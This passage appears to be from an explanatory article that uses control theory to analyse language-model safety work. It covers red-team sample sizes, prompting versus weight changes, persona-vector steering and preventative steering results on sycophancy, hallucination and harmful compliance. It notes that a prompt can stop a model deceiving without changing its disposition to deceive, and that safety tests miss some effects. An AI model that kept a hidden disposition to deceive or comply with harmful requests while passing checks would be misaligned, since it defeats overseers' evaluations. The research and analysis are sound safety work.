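as long as m is also at least N. With ten groups, 95% confidence and p = 1%, this takes 528 prompts. With p = one in a million, it takes 5.3 million. The guarantee also applies only to the kinds of prompt in the sample, so it can't rule out a harmful output that needs an unusual prompt. A developer who wants to know what users could make a model do faces the same problem as the testers who missed a trait because they used the wrong system prompt.

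In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small models for stories with a target formality score between 0 and 1. After each attempt, they told the model its story's score and whether that was too high or too low. Without examples, none of the models could cover the whole range within five turns. With five examples in the first prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still could not.

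Reaching a value is easier than hitting it on request. Even with exact feedback, the models often overshot, becoming too informal after being told they were too formal. Larger Qwen models covered more of the range, but without examples, the 14-billion-parameter version wrote stories that missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores. Results also varied by task, and Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at writing a text of a given length. Today's leading models are much larger and probably follow such requests far better, but developers still have to measure an actuator's effect for each model and task.

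### Changing an answer and changing a disposition

A prompt changes what a model writes without changing its weights. The usual linear equations allow for such inputs with an extra term in the output:

y(k) = Cx(k) + Du(k)

If x is the weights and u is a prompt, the prompt affects the output y through D but does not change the weights, because B is zero for this input. When the prompt is removed, the output returns to Cx. A model that declines to deceive because its system prompt forbids it may therefore have the same disposition to deceive as it had without the prompt.

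The same applies to steering, in which developers add a multiple of a persona vector to the activations while the model writes. Steering can control traits well. In *PERSONA* (2026), the expression of each trait rose steadily with the size of the addition, and subtracting the vector suppressed the trait. The range of control is limited, however. Steering could hardly raise traits that training had already encouraged, such as dependability, because they were so strong at the start.

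The effect of the addition also depends on the layer where developers apply it. When Balcells and colleagues changed a belief state in the first third of a model's layers, later layers often restored the original prediction, which the researchers call self-repair. The same change in the last third shifted the model's predictions to fit the new belief. A random belief had no such effect, which shows that the direction carried the right meaning and did not just disturb the model.

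In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) measured the side effects of steering by subtracting vectors for sycophancy and hallucination from three models during text generation. Each trait fell below 6%, and the answers stayed coherent in five of the six cases. In the sixth, hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, the coherence score dropped to 40% at the strongest setting. The traits were only moderate before steering, at 4% to 34%, so the test doesn't show how well steering would suppress a strong trait.

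### Steering during training

Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors to influence the weights. In preventative steering, developers add the vector for an unwanted trait while they fine-tune a model, and remove it afterwards. The weights learn less of the trait because the vector already supplies part of what is needed to fit the training data. Suppose a trait at level t fits the data best, the weights produce level a, and steering adds c. The loss is ½(a + c − t)², so training stops when a = t − c. If t is 1 and c is 0.6, the weights learn only 0.4 of the trait, and that is what remains when the steering ends.

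Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the three models on data full of sycophantic or hallucinated answers, at 13 steering strengths from 0 to 3. Without steering, fine-tuning raised these traits to between 89% and 100%. They also tested whether the models would comply with harmful requests from the HarmBench set, although the steering wasn't meant to affect this.

| Model | Trait in the training data | Trait after strongest steering | Harmful compliance without steering | Harmful compliance after strongest steering |
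|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 28% | 8% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 60% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76% | 48% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 95% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77% | 72% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70% | 91% | 6% |

The researchers removed the vector before testing, so preventative steering changed the models' own dispositions. But the hallucination vector affected refusals far more than hallucination. Most of the effect on refusals appeared at steering strengths of 1.25 or less, at which all three models still hallucinated more than 96% of the time. Training on hallucinated answers seems to have weakened refusals by itself, and the steering may mainly have prevented that damage. Either way, a vector named after one trait acted mostly on another, so a vector's name doesn't show which dispositions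 it will change.

The usual checks would have missed these side effects. Chen and Andy Arditi had recommended preventative steering because it preserves scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and those scores hardly moved in the new experiments. A single safety test could have missed them too. When Qwen2.5-14B was trained on sycophantic answers, steering left its compliance on HarmBench unchanged at 48% but raised its compliance with the unsafe requests in XSTest, another safety test, from 42% to 59%. Each setting had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.
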